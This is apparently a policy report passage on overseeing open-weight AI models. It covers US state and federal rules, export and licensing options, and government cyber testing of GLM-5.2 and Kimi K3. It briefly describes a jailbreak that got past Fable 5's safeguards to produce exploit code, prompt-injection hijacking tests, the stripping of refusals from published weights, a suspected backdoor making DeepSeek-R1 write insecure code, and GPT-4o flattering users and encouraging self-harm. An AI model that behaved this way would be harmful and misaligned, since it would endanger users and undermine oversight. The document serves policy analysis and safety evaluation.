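If its training compute did reach 10^26 operations, Z.ai would have to publish the short release report, report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. It would not have to have a safety framework, publish any risk assessment, say whether outsiders had tested the model, report on internal use or register in New York. It would not face the states' civil penalties even if it broke the rules that did apply.

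CAISI says Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, revenue would pass $500 million in 2028, and the larger set of duties would apply from 2029.

A revenue test spares small companies paperwork they can't afford, and outsiders can check revenue more easily than training compute. But revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a free model, because a company that gives its weights away may have millions of users and little income from them. It is also an unreliable guide to a company's resources. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026, so the company could presumably have paid for an audit.

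In SB 53, California's legislature stated that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, but it can't make those changes itself.

### The case for regulating companies

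Some of the thinking behind a revenue test comes from the broader argument that legal duties should depend mainly on the company, not on a particular model or its use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. SB 53 is a hybrid, since it applies to companies of a certain size but only once they train a large enough model.

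The first objection to model-based rules is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed runs, synthetic data and the computation an AI system used to discover a better training method. Caputo (2025) argues that compute rules worked because regulators could track the few large companies scaling up pre-training, and that this condition may be ending.

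The argument is stronger on risks that no test of a model would reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run many small models together as a system more dangerous than any of them alone. An auditor who examines the whole company can look for such problems. A company-based rule also doesn't need to define when a changed model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

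All of this depends on the number of developers being small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the American frontier. A group that small makes close supervision affordable, and they argue that it also makes it obvious when a company splits its spending among subsidiaries to evade the rules. Their $1 billion test would cover Z.ai only if the company spent more than nine times its 2025 revenue on research.

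They consider the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers behind the frontier. They answer that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks and need supervision. A second company-based regime might cover the other developers for a time, if there were few enough of them. If there were too many, they think restricting the use or possession of powerful models would threaten liberty, and they doubt it would work without close international coordination. They favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks.

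This is a good argument for supervising the leading developers but not for supervising only them, as its own comparison with medicine suggests. In that comparison, company-based rules suit banks, whose conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while product-based rules suit drugs, which a manufacturer usually can't make riskier after shipping. Published weights are more like drugs in this respect, so testing the model before release matters more than continuing to supervise the company, though the test also has to allow for changes other people make.

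The Cato Institute points to FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry and uses its expertise. A similar body for AI could write detailed audit rules for its members. It would have the same difficulty reaching foreign developers and people who modify published weights, unless the law could make them join.

### The federal review of 2026

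On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, says the government can have access during the 30 days before release.

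*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline for a framework to carry out the order but would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. Most of what is known about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters around 4 August, when officials discussed the framework with technology companies.

According to the most detailed account, the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the review covers closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. Companies and officials could disagree about which models are "state-of-the-art." OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

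Participation is formally voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about this even before the framework was finished. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. A government directive in June had targeted two Anthropic models, which gave them reason for caution. This pressure works on large American companies that need the government's goodwill, but it would work much less well on a developer abroad.

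Ramkumar reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. In POLITICO, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy, but doesn't limit it to American models. The difference has little practical effect because, according to the Journal, the review covers only American models. Xinhua adds that officials might later review exempt models if their capabilities jumped.

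No report of a change to the exemption has surfaced since August, but officials could have revised the framework without outsiders noticing, because it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer whose model improved enough to lose the exemption might therefore not know what the government expected of it.

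The exemption has a reasonable basis if open models are well behind the best closed ones, since government testers are scarce. Dahlkamp and colleagues also say the administration is trying to reduce security risks without losing the technology race to China. Delaying American open models could lead their users to switch to Chinese ones.

But a review before release is most valuable for models that can't be recalled, and the exemption frees those models from review. A better exemption would depend on measured capability and apply to open and closed models alike. Most open models would still be exempt, but one that matched the hacking ability of a closed model subject to review would have to be reviewed too.

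### The 2025 export rule on weights

An earlier federal rule also excluded published weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It introduced the first American export controls on model weights, along with controls on chips. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for certain recipients in allied countries.

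The rule exempted published weights, following a long-standing principle of American export law, which generally doesn't control information that is already public. The exemption had no immediate effect, because no open-weight model was then known to have used 10^26 operations. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in guarding a model when foreigners could download a better one. It would therefore have exempted more closed models as open-weight models improved.

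The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, but not to the rule's treatment of open weights.

### Banning or licensing powerful open weights

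An export licence is a poor tool for controlling open weights, because publishing them makes them available everywhere at once. To stop the spread of a dangerous model, the government would have to control publication itself. It could ban the release of weights for models above some level of capability, or require developers to pass tests to get a licence.

The best argument for requiring a licence before publication is that publication is irreversible, so fining the developer afterwards would achieve very little. Before publishing a model, the developer would also have to show how a modified version of it behaves. A licence is better than a ban because it gives developers a reason to make safer models and allows for new evidence.

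Opponents reply that an American ban would not remove Chinese models from the internet. Attackers could still download them, and American researchers and businesses could become more dependent on them. This is a strong argument against banning weights that are no more capable than those already available. It is weaker when an American developer is about to publish a model far more capable than any other open one. Delaying release would then keep the new capability from becoming openly available until foreign developers caught up, and defenders could use that time to patch their systems.

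A ban would also increase dependence on a few closed models, which is the danger described in the July 2026 industry letter. It would also deprive some defenders of models they can run themselves. A licence with a high capability threshold and privileged access for defenders would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

Any licensing system would also need enough testers to decide promptly. That looks feasible for a few unusually capable models a year, but not for every derivative, so a licence would have to cover the original release.

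### Safe harbours for developers who test

A safe harbour gives developers legal protection if they meet a standard. Developers who decline can still publish, so the government doesn't need to forbid anything.

Dean Ball proposed one version in 2025, separately from his paper with Ramakrishnan. Private bodies approved by the government would set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by their users. The arrangement could cope with more developers because the private bodies can hire more auditors as demand grows. These bodies could also update their tests faster than a legislature could.

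In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with Ball's overall vision but questions how well it would work for AI with transformative effects, or once national security dominates development. Leicht also raises concerns about liability, which is important for open weights. A wealthy company that can't prevent misuse of its published model would highly value the protection from lawsuits that certification offers. A startup with few assets, or a developer beyond the reach of American courts, has little to fear from lawsuits and so has little reason to seek certification. Private bodies might also compete for clients by loosening their standards, unless the government tested some of the models itself.

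*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. It proposes that, in return, they be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

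The institute argues that Chinese models have become the global default for open-weight AI partly because American releases are occasional and hard to plan around. Regular American releases would give users an alternative, and competition among hosting companies would keep prices close to the cost of computing. The plan appeals to auditors because closed laboratories would publish weights only after an independent evaluation, which neither state law requires.

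The schedule is the weak point, because if a laboratory's antitrust protection depends on regular releases, both the laboratory and its evaluator will be under pressure to find each model safe enough. The law would have to let a laboratory keep its protection when it withheld a model that failed the tests. Trading releases for antitrust protection also appeals only to companies that want to cooperate with competitors at the frontier, and it offers nothing to Z.ai or to a small American developer that already publishes its weights.

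### Free speech and the power to license

Any American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections.

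The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, since an algorithm produces them and nobody can read them for meaning. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and a licensing requirement based on the opinions a model expresses would look much more like censorship than one based on its ability to design a weapon.

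A well-known model for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and to allow a prompt judicial decision. Applying these rules to weights would make an indefinite review very hard to defend. The government would need a deadline, a defined set of dangerous capabilities, and test results it could show a judge. An audit regime should have these in any case, though a short deadline would make it harder to find dangers that appear only after extensive modification.

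SB 53 carries less constitutional risk because it never requires developers to get permission before publishing a model. A law that required outside testing and publication of the results, but let the developer decide whether to publish the model, would keep most of that advantage. Developers might still object that the law compelled them to speak, and it could not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model.

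### The few-developer assumption in American rules

The assumption that the rules would cover few developers held because lawmakers and officials chose narrow tests. High compute and revenue thresholds limit the number of developers under the state regimes, and the federal review covers only the strongest closed models. The assumption that regulators could reach those developers held for large American companies but was weak for Z.ai, which would escape most of the state duties even if it met the compute threshold. The assumption that developers control their models after release failed for published weights, because a developer has few ways to learn of incidents and no way to withdraw the copies. The assumption that the model in use is the one that was audited held only for changes by the original developer.

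The remaining oversight was mainly disclosure. California would require a large developer that published a frontier model's weights to provide a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments, and could fine it for breaking its own promises. Neither state law required even the short release report for the open-weight models with known training compute, including Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the federal review reportedly left them out.

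## GLM-5.2 and government testing without the developer's help

The US government can act quickly against a closed model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and both versions went offline worldwide. On 16 June China's Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. No American agency could have stopped or reversed that release, but the American and British governments both tested the model without asking Z.ai for anything.

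### The directive and the release

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a requirement to obtain an export licence. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

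Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two steps, so some sources date it to 13 June and others to 16 June. According to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, a standard free licence. ifeng's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 17 June, probably because of the time difference. The important date for an auditor is 16 June, because Z.ai could still have changed or withdrawn the model until then.

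The directive ended on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the other conditions in the Commerce Department's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

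Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in response to the directive, because training takes months, but it may have chosen how to present the model with the directive in mind. TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* announced the subscriber launch for 5:21 in the evening, the same clock time as the directive, and Z.ai promised "technical access without borders" on the model's Hugging Face page. Park, in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, calls the timing deliberate positioning. GLM-5.2 was no replacement for the models that Anthropic had withdrawn, since it scored far below even Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on tests of hacking ability.

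The two events do show how differently the government's powers work on closed and open-weight models. The Commerce Department withdrew a closed model in an evening and obtained a change to its safeguards in under three weeks. The department had no equivalent power over GLM-5.2, although Z.ai was already on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the company.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the finding is correct, the government withdrew a model over behaviour that was already available from a model anyone could download for free.

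### What CAISI did with the weights

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, a month after the weights came out (CAISI, 2026). It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't watch the tests or give the testers a better-behaved version. CAISI used a compressed copy because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

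CAISI needed more help from developers to test the closed American models than to test GLM-5.2. To measure the closed models' full abilities, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so the developers must have cooperated.

To compare models, CAISI combined 15 benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method from the design of human exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures across 35 models. On the scale CAISI uses, the relationship is:

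chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. A model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of success, or about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking ability, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

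A single scale is convenient for tracking progress, but it hides large differences between tasks. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | Not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
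| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 almost tied with the closed models on science questions but scored about half as high as the best of them on PortBench, a test that CAISI created and keeps private so developers can't train on its tasks. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. An outside auditor should be able to correct a developer's claims like this, and CAISI needed only the weights and its own test to do so.

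ExploitBench is the more worrying test for security. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible steps the model achieves, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, far below Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but a model doesn't have to match the leader to help an attacker.

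The results on safeguards were mixed:

- *Openly malicious hacking requests.* GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.
- *Building attacks step by step.* It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which nobody stated a malicious purpose.
- *Sensitive biology questions.* It answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.
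- *Hijacking.* None of 31 public attacks succeeded in taking over GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails, calendars or documents. It held out longer against custom-made attacks than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. Anyone who runs the weights can remove those refusals, so the results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it. CAISI also tested the model without the filters that a host might add, and it warns that Z.ai's own service could give different results.

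Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI supplied information on all three that the developer hadn't given its users.

### Measuring the capability lag

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. This capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. UK AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

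The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

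The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack by itself from start to finish. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even at release. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

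Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees the larger gap on cyber ranges as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. This is plausible, but UK AISI is more cautious because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

It also lists limits that affect both kinds of test. The ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected network. The institute probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how far behind open-weight models are in other fields, such as biology.

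This kind of lag can only be measured after an open-weight model has caught up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came four months after the models it matched, but those models predated the jumps. UK AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If that takes a year, the lag for the abilities that worry defenders most will be twelve months, even though the figure published in July was 4 to 7 months.

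### Kimi K3 and other estimates

The next test came within days, while Moonshot still offered Kimi K3 only as an online service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They could have run the rest on their own machines after the weights were released, but the model would already have been public.

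Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month. The increase is larger than the stated margin of error, so small differences between scores deserve little weight. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

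However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Repeated attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

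The assessment gave the public some warning before the weights came out, more than anyone had before GLM-5.2. But if the results had been alarming, neither government would have had an obvious way to make Moonshot delay the release.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the model and the subject.

| Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
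| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure comes from Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026), and Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Reports on Chinese models give a wider range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla estimate. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives 3 to 12 months in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

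The lag may no longer be shrinking. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3 than CAISI did for GLM-5.2, though the two used different methods. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with chips and a crackdown on distillation. A regulator would do better to plan for a lag of roughly four to nine months than to assume that the decline between 2025 and mid-2026 will continue.

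### What the weights can't reveal

Testers can run most of the tests in Mökander and colleagues' model audit using only the published weights, but they can miss behaviour they don't think to look for. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites this finding and calls for tests for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. An auditor who could inspect the training data and interview the staff would have a better idea where to look, but a company that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to hand over the records.

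Other questions are about the company, and testing the model won't answer them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. An auditor could check this against purchase records and computing logs, but not against the weights. An auditor would also need company records to check the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Similar answers from the two models might arouse suspicion, but could also come from similar training data.

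The most important gap is what Z.ai knew before it published GLM-5.2. It may have tested the model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and decided that the risk was acceptable, or it may have run no such tests. Z.ai hasn't said which. A governance audit would find out who decided to release the model, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected. It would also cover models that Z.ai uses internally and hasn't released, and the company's relations with the state, which nobody can examine by downloading a model. The House committee's report has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force.

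### Is openness a form of oversight?

The testing of GLM-5.2 supports part of the July industry letter's argument that open weights let many more people look for faults. Two governments tested the same weights that the public had, without negotiating access, signing nondisclosure agreements or letting Z.ai see a draft. Z.ai could not have stopped CAISI from contradicting its claims about coding.

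But oversight normally includes some way to act on what the tests find. When the Commerce Department learned that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, it forced the model offline until Anthropic had fixed the problem. CAISI, which is part of the same department, published its finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks in its tests, but Z.ai didn't have to reply or fix anything.

The Fable 5 case isn't a good example of oversight either. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and it argues that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear technical grounds. So the government lacked an adequate procedure for using its power over the closed model, and it had almost no power to act on its evidence about the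 open-weight one.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it or report the results. According to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article counts only five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year, which is a modest sum for a government. As more developers publish capable models, though, testers will have to choose which ones to examine.

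Public results can still influence the people who choose models. A bank might reject GLM-5.2 after reading CAISI's biology and hacking results, or add its own filters. Just Security proposes turning such tests into standards that cloud companies and government buyers could adopt, and using them as evidence for barring American firms from hosting particular Chinese models. These measures put commercial pressure on the developer but not on attackers, who have no reason to prefer a model that passes. Openness therefore provides good evidence for oversight but makes its remaining steps harder.

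### What Chinese rules ask of Z.ai

Chinese officials can demand much of the information that a foreign governance auditor would want from Z.ai but can't get. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. During an inspection, a provider has to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work.

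They want it for partly different reasons. China's measures strongly emphasise content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and foreign users can't read the assessments. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. They clearly cover Z.ai's chatbot for Chinese users, but it is much less clear that posting weights for foreigners to download creates any separate duty.

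Chinese officials have had reasons both to encourage and to limit open release. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* promotes GLM-5.2 as free to download and use commercially. Park's article, from about the same time, describes the national government as considering restrictions.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's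 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

GLM-5.2 should fall under the exemption for public technology, because its weights have been public since June. A future model is a harder case, because its weights aren't public until Z.ai publishes them. If the final rules treat that first publication as an export, even a simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to review the model before release, which no foreign government has for Z.ai's models. Officials could use that review to ask for dangerous-capability tests, but the known terms of the draft cover export controls and don't require such tests. The exemption resembles the one in the abandoned American export rule of 2025.

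### Using the lag to prepare

Even if nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-weight model, defenders can prepare for it. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model without the same safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for defence.

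The plan doesn't depend on Z.ai's cooperation, which is its great advantage. It does depend on time:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to find flaws − time to install fixes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get access to a closed model one month after its release, spend two months finding flaws and need four more to install the fixes. They finish seven months after the release. If the lag before attackers get a comparable model is ten months, defenders finish three months early, and if it is seven, they finish just in time. If it is four, they have found the flaws but installed only a quarter of the fixes when attackers get the model.

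The plan fails gradually as the lag shrinks, because more organisations become too slow to update in time. A company that updates its software automatically within days can still benefit from a lag of four months. Hospitals and factories with old equipment may need a year, so they could already be too slow at the longer lags of 2025. With a shorter lag, defenders would have to prioritise the most exposed systems and rely more on protections that work before a fix is ready, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet.

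Governments can also waste the time they have. The June directive was meant to keep a capable model from attackers, but it also kept it from the people preparing for the next one. It took Fable 5 offline for about 19 days, roughly a sixth of a four-month lag. Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but Anthropic was still working to restore access for others at the end of June. Defenders still had older models, so they didn't lose the whole period.

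Faster testing would help. CAISI took a month to publish its findings on GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. According to Huxiu's translation, CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, and the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue alerts. Three days would be enough for standard benchmarks, but probably not for careful work on custom attacks or hidden behaviour. Publishing a quick first result and a fuller report later seems a sensible compromise.

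Giving defenders earlier access would add more preparation time than quicker reports would. If a closed developer gives them a model two months before its public release, they can start preparing two months sooner, whatever open-weight developers do. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access as part of its June commitments, but government testers don't maintain hospital networks. Thinking Machines' proposal to give selected defenders access first would serve the same purpose for an open-weight model, if its developer were willing to delay the public release.

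Extra months are worth much less against some dangers, such as a new virus, because people can't be patched the way a browser can. The CNAS report notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, above a human average of 22.6%. Defences such as vaccines, better ventilation and screening of DNA orders can take years to put in place. UK AISI's lag also doesn't apply to biology. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues for combining preparation with technical safeguards and new standards. For biology in particular, preparation alone would be a poor substitute for testing a model before its weights are public.

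### The few-developer assumption after GLM-5.2

The assumption about number held for the moment, because only a handful of open-weight models at any one time were strong enough to warrant close government testing. The assumption about reach failed for American and British auditors, who could examine the weights but not the company, although Chinese regulators could reach the company. The assumption about control failed on 16 June, when Z.ai published the weights. The assumption about sameness held unusually well on the day of release, because testers and users downloaded the same file, but it failed once people ran the model with different settings or changed the weights.

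The remaining oversight consisted of public testing after release, Chinese supervision whose results foreigners couldn't see, and whatever preparation defenders managed during the lag. None of these could require Z.ai to test its next model for misuse before publishing it.

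## gpt-oss and testing a model as if it had already been modified

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after the weights were public and with the model's refusals still in place. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, OpenAI trained harmful versions of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, measured what they could do and had outside experts review the method.

### The last chance to stop a model

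In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not take those copies back. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can respond to an audit finding by training the model further, delaying the release or keeping the model closed, but afterwards it can only warn people about the problem.

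Testing before release helps only if it covers the versions people will run. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only the released version, not copies whose safeguards people have removed or accidentally weakened.

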